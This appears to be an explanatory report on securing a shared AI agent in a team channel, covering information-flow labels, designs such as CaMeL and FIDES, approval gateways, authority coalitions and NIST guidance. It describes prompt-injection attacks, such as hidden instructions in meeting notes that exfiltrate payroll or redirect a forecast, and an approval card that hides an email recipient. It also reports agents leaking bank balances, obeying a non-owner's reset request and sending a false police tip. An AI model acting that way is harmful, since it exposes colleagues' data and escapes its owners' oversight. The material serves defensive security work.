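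The harness also helped when instructions conflicted, raising GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy from 30.9% to 78.1%. A loop that runs the benchmark's own scoring checks on each reply and sends failures back for revision accounted for 6.5 points of that gain. This test is less circular than the privacy test, because a user who sets a 100-word limit would presumably want software to count the words.

Running a Worker for each user raised DeepSeek's average token use per scenario from 29,800 to 151,600, although the average scenario took slightly less time because the Workers ran in parallel. The design also gives each person a separate reply and checks it against that person's rights. In the budget channel, all four people read the same reply, so the check would have to cover the rights of all four.

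### Labels that follow the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls access control a "gate". It decides only whether the agent may have a resource. Once the agent has payroll data, access control has no further effect on what happens to that data. Information-flow control labels each item and copies the label to anything the agent makes from it, so the protection depends on where a sentence came from, however the model words it.

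Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the item and t says how far to trust its source. When the agent combines two items, the result keeps only the readers they have in common and the lower level of trust:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose Dana asks in the channel for a summary of whether salaries and travel fit the budget, and the agent merges payroll with the forecast:

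1. Payroll arrives with the label ({Dana}, trusted).
2. The forecast arrives with ({Dana, Ben}, trusted).
3. The summary gets ({Dana} ∩ {Dana, Ben}, trusted), which is ({Dana}, trusted).
4. Before posting, the software looks up the channel's members and removes the permitted readers: {Dana, Ben, Chen, Gia} \ {Dana} = {Ben, Chen, Gia}.
5. Three people remain who may not read the summary, so the software blocks the post or sends the summary to Dana alone.

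This is a practical way to apply the audience rule to text the agent wrote. If the agent had also read the notes, which Gia partly wrote, the label would become ({Dana}, untrusted), and the software could then refuse to make a payment.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example with email. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered messages. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

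{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't answer Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could have answered him on its own.

### When nobody may read the answer

In that example the agent can't reply to Priya either, even about her own email. Ideally each reply's label would reflect only the emails that influenced it, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracking labels precisely through a language model as an unsolved problem. The software therefore has to assume that everything in the context affected the output.

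In a long conversation, the set of permitted readers can therefore only shrink. After Dana's question, the agent's context contains payroll. If Chen then asks what the notes say about the software release, the answer has the label {Dana}, although it uses nothing but the notes. If the agent goes on to read the code for Chen, the permitted readers are

{Dana} ∩ {Chen} = ∅

and it may not tell anyone anything.

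A company can avoid some of this by starting a new context for each request, as the Workers do for each user. But then the agent can't follow a discussion where one question builds on another. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, instead keep much of the data away from the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. Suppose Dana asks the agent to send the forecast to whoever the notes name as travel coordinator:

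1. A privileged model sees Dana's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: read the notes, extract the coordinator's address, read the forecast, and send it to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before it sends the forecast, a policy function inspects these records and allows or denies the call.

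If Gia hides an instruction in the notes to copy out payroll, it has no effect, because the model that reads the notes can't add a step to the program. But Gia could also write that she is the travel coordinator, and the same program would then send the forecast to her. The policy in step 4 can prevent this, because only Dana and Ben may read the forecast.

The company has to supply that policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that without policies, CaMeL still separates the two models but doesn't check where data flows.

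CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. It may reject some safe programs because it has to allow for every possible path through a loop. Checks that depend on actual reader lists still have to wait until the program runs, and a channel's membership could change in the meantime.

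### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design built around the usual loop in which a model chooses one tool call after another. When a tool returns data that would tighten the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. To summarize the notes for Ben, the planner can pass the variable to a quarantined model and send him the result without reading either. Gia's hidden line could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the planner open payroll.

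The planner may also open a variable and accept the tighter label. It needs to do this for tasks such as working through a to-do list, where the next step depends on what the list contains. In CaMeL, by contrast, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

FIDES can apply looser rules to very short answers. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, an untrusted email can influence the planner by at most one bit per answer, and a policy may allow that risk. Looser rules are more dangerous for secrets, because Gia could work out a salary from a series of yes-or-no answers.

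Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

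In separate runs with planted instructions, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without policy checks, and none succeeded once the checks were on. Adding the checks to the basic agent cut its average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered some of that loss, reaching 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so the exact drops in task completion are out of date.

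The set-up partly explains why no attack succeeded, much as with *Harness-MU*. The researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from, though it could mark all outside text as untrusted and accept that more tasks would fail.

These results also provide little evidence about whether the design can keep colleagues' data apart. The design assumes that the user is trustworthy, and in the tests the researchers used variables only to hide untrusted data, not confidential data.

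### An exception that doesn't suit a group

The assumption of one trustworthy user also affects how companies might use reader labels in a channel. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Teams compares the channel's members with the message's permitted readers. If some members may not read the message, the policy lists them and leaves the decision to a person. But it skips this comparison and allows the message if the agent wrote it in a trusted context.

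Costa and colleagues justify such an exception by reasoning that if the agent has read nothing untrusted, no attacker can have prompted the disclosure, so the user presumably intended it. That makes sense for a personal assistant. In the budget channel, however, the exception would let the agent post the summary of payroll and forecast, since both sources are trusted, even if Dana had forgotten that Gia was there. If the agent uses its own permissions, a question from Ben could lead it to release salaries in the same way.

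A company with a shared agent should therefore drop the exception and compare the readers every time. It should also label users' messages. FIDES normally treats them as trusted and public, but it accepts other labels. Dana's private remark about the hiring freeze could then have the label {Dana}, which would stop the agent from repeating it to Chen.

### Rules that users can't relax

With ordinary file sharing, a document's owner can usually give others access. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that neither users nor programs can relax. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents with a system called SEAGENT. It assigns security attributes to agents, tools and databases, and records in a graph how information has moved between them. Policies then determine which paths through the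 graph to allow, which to block, and which to ask the user about.

Their example is a smart home in which guests can leave messages but only the owner may ask for the front door to be opened. The researchers combined the owner's request to read the guests' messages with a guest's instruction to open the door. The attack remained practical against a model trained to resist prompt injection. An administrator could forbid any path from a guest's message to the door. In the budget channel, the equivalent rule would forbid any path from text Gia wrote to the payroll tool.

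Ji and colleagues report that SEAGENT stopped every attack in their tests and completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other, completed up to 34% fewer. SEAGENT may reduce task completion less than FIDES does because its rules can single out a few dangerous paths, but the two were tested on mostly different benchmarks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

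SEAGENT's rules are also only as detailed as its attributes. A rule about the payroll tool as a whole can't distinguish a department's total from one person's salary. The SEAGENT paper assumes that agents exceed their authority only when someone attacks them, so its tests don't cover honest mistakes, such as when Shane Mac's agent posted bank balances in Slack.

### Getting more work done under the same rules

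Earlier systems often failed tasks because the model wasn't given the rules and kept proposing calls that the software blocked. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES so that the model is given the labels and policies and can plan around them. Without human help, the extended version completed up to 9% more of the AgentDojo tasks than FIDES did. They also argue that earlier comparisons overstate how much enforcement limits agents. The unprotected agents in those tests acted freely, whereas real products often ask a person before a risky action.

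APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, makes two main changes to the checks. One is that before allowing a tool call, it works out what the conversation's label would be after the call. This matters if one tool both reads the forecast and emails it to someone, because the label doesn't yet include the forecast when the call begins.

APPA can also create a temporary copy of the conversation to read restricted data. The copy may return only a value of a fixed type, such as a number within set limits, so the main conversation can keep its wider label. The value isn't automatically public, however. If the copy reads payroll and returns "yes", Ben may see the answer only if the company has decided that such answers can be shared.

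The researchers tested APPA on 20 simulated company workflows of their own with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Protection | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0–92.5% | 30.0–39.5% |
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| FIDES, two configurations | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The first two rows suggest that good enforcement can now lower task completion by only a few percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies, and to 35.0% when the software blocked calls without suggesting a permitted alternative. These two features account for much of the result.

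The row for FIDES is less informative because the researchers configured it themselves, and their policies left out several rules the benchmark tests, such as who exactly may receive a document. On another benchmark, one of the FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek under ordinary conditions. The difference between the systems therefore depends heavily on which rules their policies include.

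### What companies can use now

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. The labels Microsoft describes for this feature distinguish public data, private data and details about a person's identity, but don't list individual readers. In the budget channel, payroll and the forecast would both be "private", so the labels wouldn't show that Ben may read one but not the other. Microsoft's separate gateway for connecting tools does support reader lists, but so far only for selected tools.

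Developers also have to label every source. The Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if Dana's team forgot to label the payroll connection, the software would let the agent post salaries anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether stricter defaults would be better. They would be for sensitive data, even though a forgotten label would then block legitimate work. APPA has a stricter default: it treats a missing label as unknown and blocks any action that depends on it.

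An agent that serves a channel for months needs its labels to last as long as its memory. *SPA* (2026) develops flow control for agents that persist from one request to the next.

### Permissions, identities and judgement

All of these controls rely on sharing settings and identity checks from elsewhere, and better enforcement can't correct errors in them. If Dana shares a salary summary too widely, its label will list all staff. If the platform mistakes an impostor for Dana, the software will send him whatever she is allowed to read.

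Labels also don't measure what a summary reveals. If everyone in the channel may see the departmental salary totals, and the notes mention that the legal department has one employee, the combined label allows the agent to put the two together and state that person's salary.

Labels can also be too strict. A salary total for a department of fifty people reveals almost nothing about any one person's salary, but if the agent calculates it from payroll, only Dana may read it. Someone has to decide that this result is safe to share more widely.

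An agent's actions can also reveal information. Suppose it opens the recruitment system only if payroll leaves room for another analyst. Anyone who sees it open the system learns that there is room, even though no text from payroll has reached them. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because blocking every such inference would prevent the agent from doing almost anything visible after reading confidential data.

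*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model call to decide whether to release an output. That call receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if its meaning is unrelated to those records. It might catch "fifty-six thousand", which a search for "56,000" would miss. But the protection again depends on a model's judgement, and the rule would also reject the harmless departmental total because it is related to payroll.

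Kolluri and colleagues do not let their agent ask for general permission to share confidential data more widely, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. They prefer to have a person approve each action. For a fact that people need every month, such as the salary totals of the larger departments, Dana could decide once to have it labelled for all four members of the channel.

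## Who must approve an action, and who is recorded as its author?

Many products stop and ask a person when the software can't judge whether an action is appropriate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in real use relied on some form of approval before an action. It's clear who should answer when the agent is a personal assistant, but less clear in the budget channel, where four people see the question.

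### One payment, three people

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $4,800 and Ben asks the agent to pay it. The agent posts a card with an "Approve" button in the channel. Chen recognises the supplier and clicks the button. The agent then pays through a bank connection that uses Dana's login.

A human approved the payment, but that human was Chen, who has no authority over the company's money. Dana does, and she may not have read the thread. Ben could also have clicked the button himself, which would have added nothing to his request. In a similar case from *Agents of Chaos*, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the non-owner who had requested it.

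An approval can provide a second look, authority, or both. Almost anyone who knows the facts can provide a second look. Chen, for example, might have noticed that the company had already paid this invoice. Authority has to come from someone entitled to make the decision.

The person an action affects isn't always the right person to approve it. The payment affects Dana because she is responsible for the budget, so she should decide. A refund of Chen's travel costs would affect Chen, but he shouldn't approve a payment to himself. If the agent is considering telling a client about an employee's medical leave, the employee's consent matters more than a manager's.

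### What the approval has to cover

A sound approval of Ben's request could look like this:

```
approver:  Dana, verified with a passkey on her phone
action:    pay 4,800 dollars, once
resource:  company account, to the supplier, for invoice 1182
expires:   today at 17:00
```

Without the first line, the agent could accept approval from anyone. Without the exact action and resource, it could get approval for one payment and make another. Without an expiry, an approval given in March could release a payment in June. European rules for online payments already require part of this, because the code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw, and changing either one invalidates the code.

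*Approve What, Exactly?* describes a gateway outside the agent that applies the same idea to any tool call. It turns the call x into a standard description, computes a fingerprint H(x), and has the user's phone sign the fingerprint. A call x′ may run only if

H(x′) = H(x)

so changing a single digit of the amount makes the approval useless. In scripted trials, approvals that didn't cover the exact call let an attacker substitute another action every time, and the gateway stopped this. The researchers also examined ten existing agent programs. In four of the eight where they could test it, the action could change after approval.

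An action that exactly matches its approval can still be wrong if circumstances change. If Dana approves a payment and a colleague then pays the invoice by hand, the agent's payment still matches what she approved, but the company pays twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore also ties an approval to the current state of the task and lets it work only once, so a retry can't reuse it.

The approver also has to see what the call really does. In one test, an agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss, but the email had a second, hidden recipient. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the email when the approval card showed the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient. All 15 refused when the gateway wrote the card from the call itself. Over the whole test, cards written from the call raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to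 98%. No people took part, so the figures don't measure how often Dana would notice.

This research assumes one user who owns the phone. In a channel, the software also needs a list of people who may approve each action, and must check when the action runs that the approver is on it. If the company wants two people involved in every payment, the software must also check that the approver isn't the requester.

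### Which groups can make it happen?

Companies often add reviewers so that no single participant has too much power. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check whether this works. For each outcome, they look for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of people or AI models that can bring the outcome about but would fail if any member dropped out. A person or model counts as a member only if it carries out part of the action or makes a new decision that the action needs, so a login stored earlier does not add anyone to the coalition.

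If anyone in the budget channel may click the button, the coalitions for the agent's payment are

{agent, Ben}, {agent, Chen}, {agent, Gia}, {agent, Dana}

Dana's stored login makes all four coalitions possible, but only the last needs a decision from her. If the company accepts only Dana's click, {agent, Dana} is the only coalition left. Both arrangements need two participants, so you can't tell from the number whether the right person decides. If the payment system also required a signed request from Ben, the coalition would be {agent, Ben, Dana}.

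The paper summarises such coalitions in three measures. System authority is the share of listed outcomes that a system can bring about at all. Authority separation is the average size of the smallest coalition for those outcomes. Principal authority describes one participant p:

a(p) = (1/n) Σ 1/d(p, x)

Here n is the number of outcomes, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p. An outcome that p can bring about alone adds 1, one that p needs one partner to bring about adds ½, and one that p can't help with adds 0.

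The researchers applied this to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, in 13 configurations. They studied the source code and ran controlled experiments on 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials. These are some of the results:

| Configuration | Outcomes possible | One participant enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
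| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build or plan mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

Full access sounds like a large increase in what Codex can do, but it adds only two outcomes. The main change is that Codex no longer needs anyone's approval, which raises its principal authority from

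(318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.764

to 1. OpenCode's plan mode restricts ordinary file editing but leaves the agent able to run commands, so it can still bring about the same 537 outcomes alone. Gemini's plan mode removes the command line and cuts the outcomes from 552 to 76. The budget channel could have OpenCode's problem if the payment tool required Dana's approval but the agent could also pay through the bank's website.

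Adding agents doesn't necessarily divide authority. Codex can start further assistants, each with the same score as the first. Chen, Jing and colleagues call this replication, because every copy can act without the others. They call it separation when an added participant becomes necessary, as Gemini's reviewer is for most outcomes. A reviewer can also gain power of its own. In one Codex mode, the model that reviews requests can bring about 134 of the outcomes without help.

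The same distinction applies to people. If the operations director may approve payments whenever Dana is away, two people can each release money alone. If both must approve, neither can release money alone, but payments can be delayed when either is on holiday.

The method shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely or harmful they are. It counts a careless reviewer as a full participant. The researchers tested coding tools rather than shared channels. If they missed a route, some outcomes may need fewer participants than the table shows.

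### Actions that outlast the request

Ben may want the agent to pay a supplier on the first of every month, even when he is on holiday or has left the company. The agent can rely on consent Dana gave earlier, its own account, or a new approval for each payment.

| Basis | On the first of the month | If Dana loses authority over payments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored consent | The agent pays within limits Dana set | Payments should stop, if the software checks | Circumstances may have changed since she agreed |
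| Agent's own account | The agent pays with rights from an administrator | Payments continue | Nobody decides on the individual payment |
| Fresh approval | The agent asks Dana and waits | Someone else has to approve | Late payments and careless clicks |

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes storing consent as a signed mandate that lists the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may pass its authority on, and an expiry date. The record of each action has separate entries for whether the agent stayed within the mandate and whether a person approved that action, so Dana's consent in January can't be logged as a decision about the payment in June.

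A mandate should also limit the total. Dana could fix the payee and allow twelve payments of at most 500 dollars, so a mistake could cost at most

12 × 500 = 6,000 dollars

If an approval limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments, someone could split a large invoice into small ones. This matters most when an event starts the action. If the agent pays whenever an invoice arrives by email, an outsider determines when it pays and, within the limits, how much.

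An agent's own account is easy to shut down. According to Anthropic, revoking Claude Tag's identity ends its access everywhere that identity was in use. But this would also stop every other task that depends on the identity, whereas Dana could withdraw one mandate without affecting the rest.

Fresh approval gives the strongest evidence of a decision, but only if the person reads the request. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who get too many prompts start to click "allow" by reflex. In the tests of the approval gateway, simulated human approvers still gave in to floods of requests 45% to 60% of the time. The company should therefore keep fresh approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo, and let a narrow mandate cover the monthly bill.

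### When permission ends halfway

Suppose the agent starts making a series of ten payments at 9:00 with a token that lasts an hour, and the company withdraws Dana's authority at 9:05. If the bank checks only the token, the agent can keep paying for another 55 minutes. Checking Dana's current authority before each payment nearly eliminates this delay.

Kovalsky writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that agents typically authenticate once and then act for the rest of the session without another check. He works for the security vendor Netskope, but he gives a real example of the harm lasting access can do. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations.

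Stopping at once can leave a job half done. If four of the ten payments have gone out, the agent can't recall the money and may no longer have the right to cancel anything. It should stop, report which payments it made, and pass the rest to whoever has taken over Dana's responsibility. Like a shared agent, a schedule needs a new owner when people leave.

### Reconstructing who did what

After Ben's payment, the chat platform's log shows that Ben asked and Chen clicked. The log of the agent's program shows that it read an invoice and called the payment tool. The bank's log shows that Dana paid 4,800 dollars. All three are accurate, but an auditor who saw only the bank's log would name Dana as the author. To show whose authority the agent used, the company needs a record that joins them:

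```
task:        7731
requester:   Ben, user ID and message
sources:     supplier's email; meeting notes by Gia and Ben
agent:       budget agent
credential:  Dana's bank login
action:      pay 4,800 dollars to the supplier, invoice 1182
approver:    Chen, 10:41, with the text he saw
rule:        any channel member may approve
outcome:     paid at 10:42
recipients:  supplier; confirmation seen by Dana, Ben, Chen and Gia
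```

The line for the rule is easy to forget, but here it identifies the mistake. Chen did what the company's settings allowed.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) proposes a similar, digitally signed record of the human on whose behalf the agent acted, the service account, the agent, their permissions at the time, the approver, the decision and the outcome. It would also store the context behind the decision, which could include the sources. But it has no separate field for the people who read the result, and its single "human principal" doesn't fit a payment that Ben requested and Dana's rights made possible.

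The signature matters if someone later disputes the approval. The *aiAuthZ* gateway shares a separate secret key with each user, so a code made with that key can't prove to an outsider whether the user or the gateway created it. A passkey signature can, because the private key stays on the user's device and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten agent programs they examined produces an approval record that an outsider can verify.

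Current products record only some of what the company needs. Claude Tag logs every routine, memory write and network call made with the agent's credentials, and connected systems also log its actions under its own account. The account name distinguishes Claude's actions from Dana's, but it doesn't show which colleague requested them. If an agent uses its creator's login, the account name doesn't even distinguish the agent's actions from its creator's.

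The agent must not be able to edit the record. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on the receiving system's log as independent evidence. For the payment, that log is the bank's, which is independent but contains the wrong name. The company therefore needs both logs and a task number that links them, and it must keep them long enough. The article mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in July 2026, which went unnoticed for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the relevant entries before anyone noticed the tip.

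### Official guidance

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that consists mostly of questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves an action, and how to make logs that nobody can secretly alter. They also ask how to determine whether users may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources, a question close to the audience problem in a shared channel. The planned project covers agents inside companies and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

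In August, NIST argued that sharing credentials with agents destroys accountability, and that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. Paying the supplier with Dana's login is the kind of practice it warns against. NIST published ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and that NIST wants agents to have temporary, revocable access and a record they can't alter. NIST also wants each agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. In the channel, that would be Ben, so the company would still have to record Chen and Dana separately. NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans a practical guide with worked examples.

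The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026. According to Kovalsky, its main instruction is to know exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to check again as that changes. Enterprise Security Tech reports a warning that compromised agents with excessive permissions could approve payments while appearing legitimate in the logs.

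On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Their document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The payment to the supplier would therefore fall outside the definition if a hidden line in Gia's notes had led the agent to make it, but could fall within it if the agent had paid without any such instruction. This classification doesn't determine who is legally liable for the money, and the company could apply it only if it had logged what the agent read.
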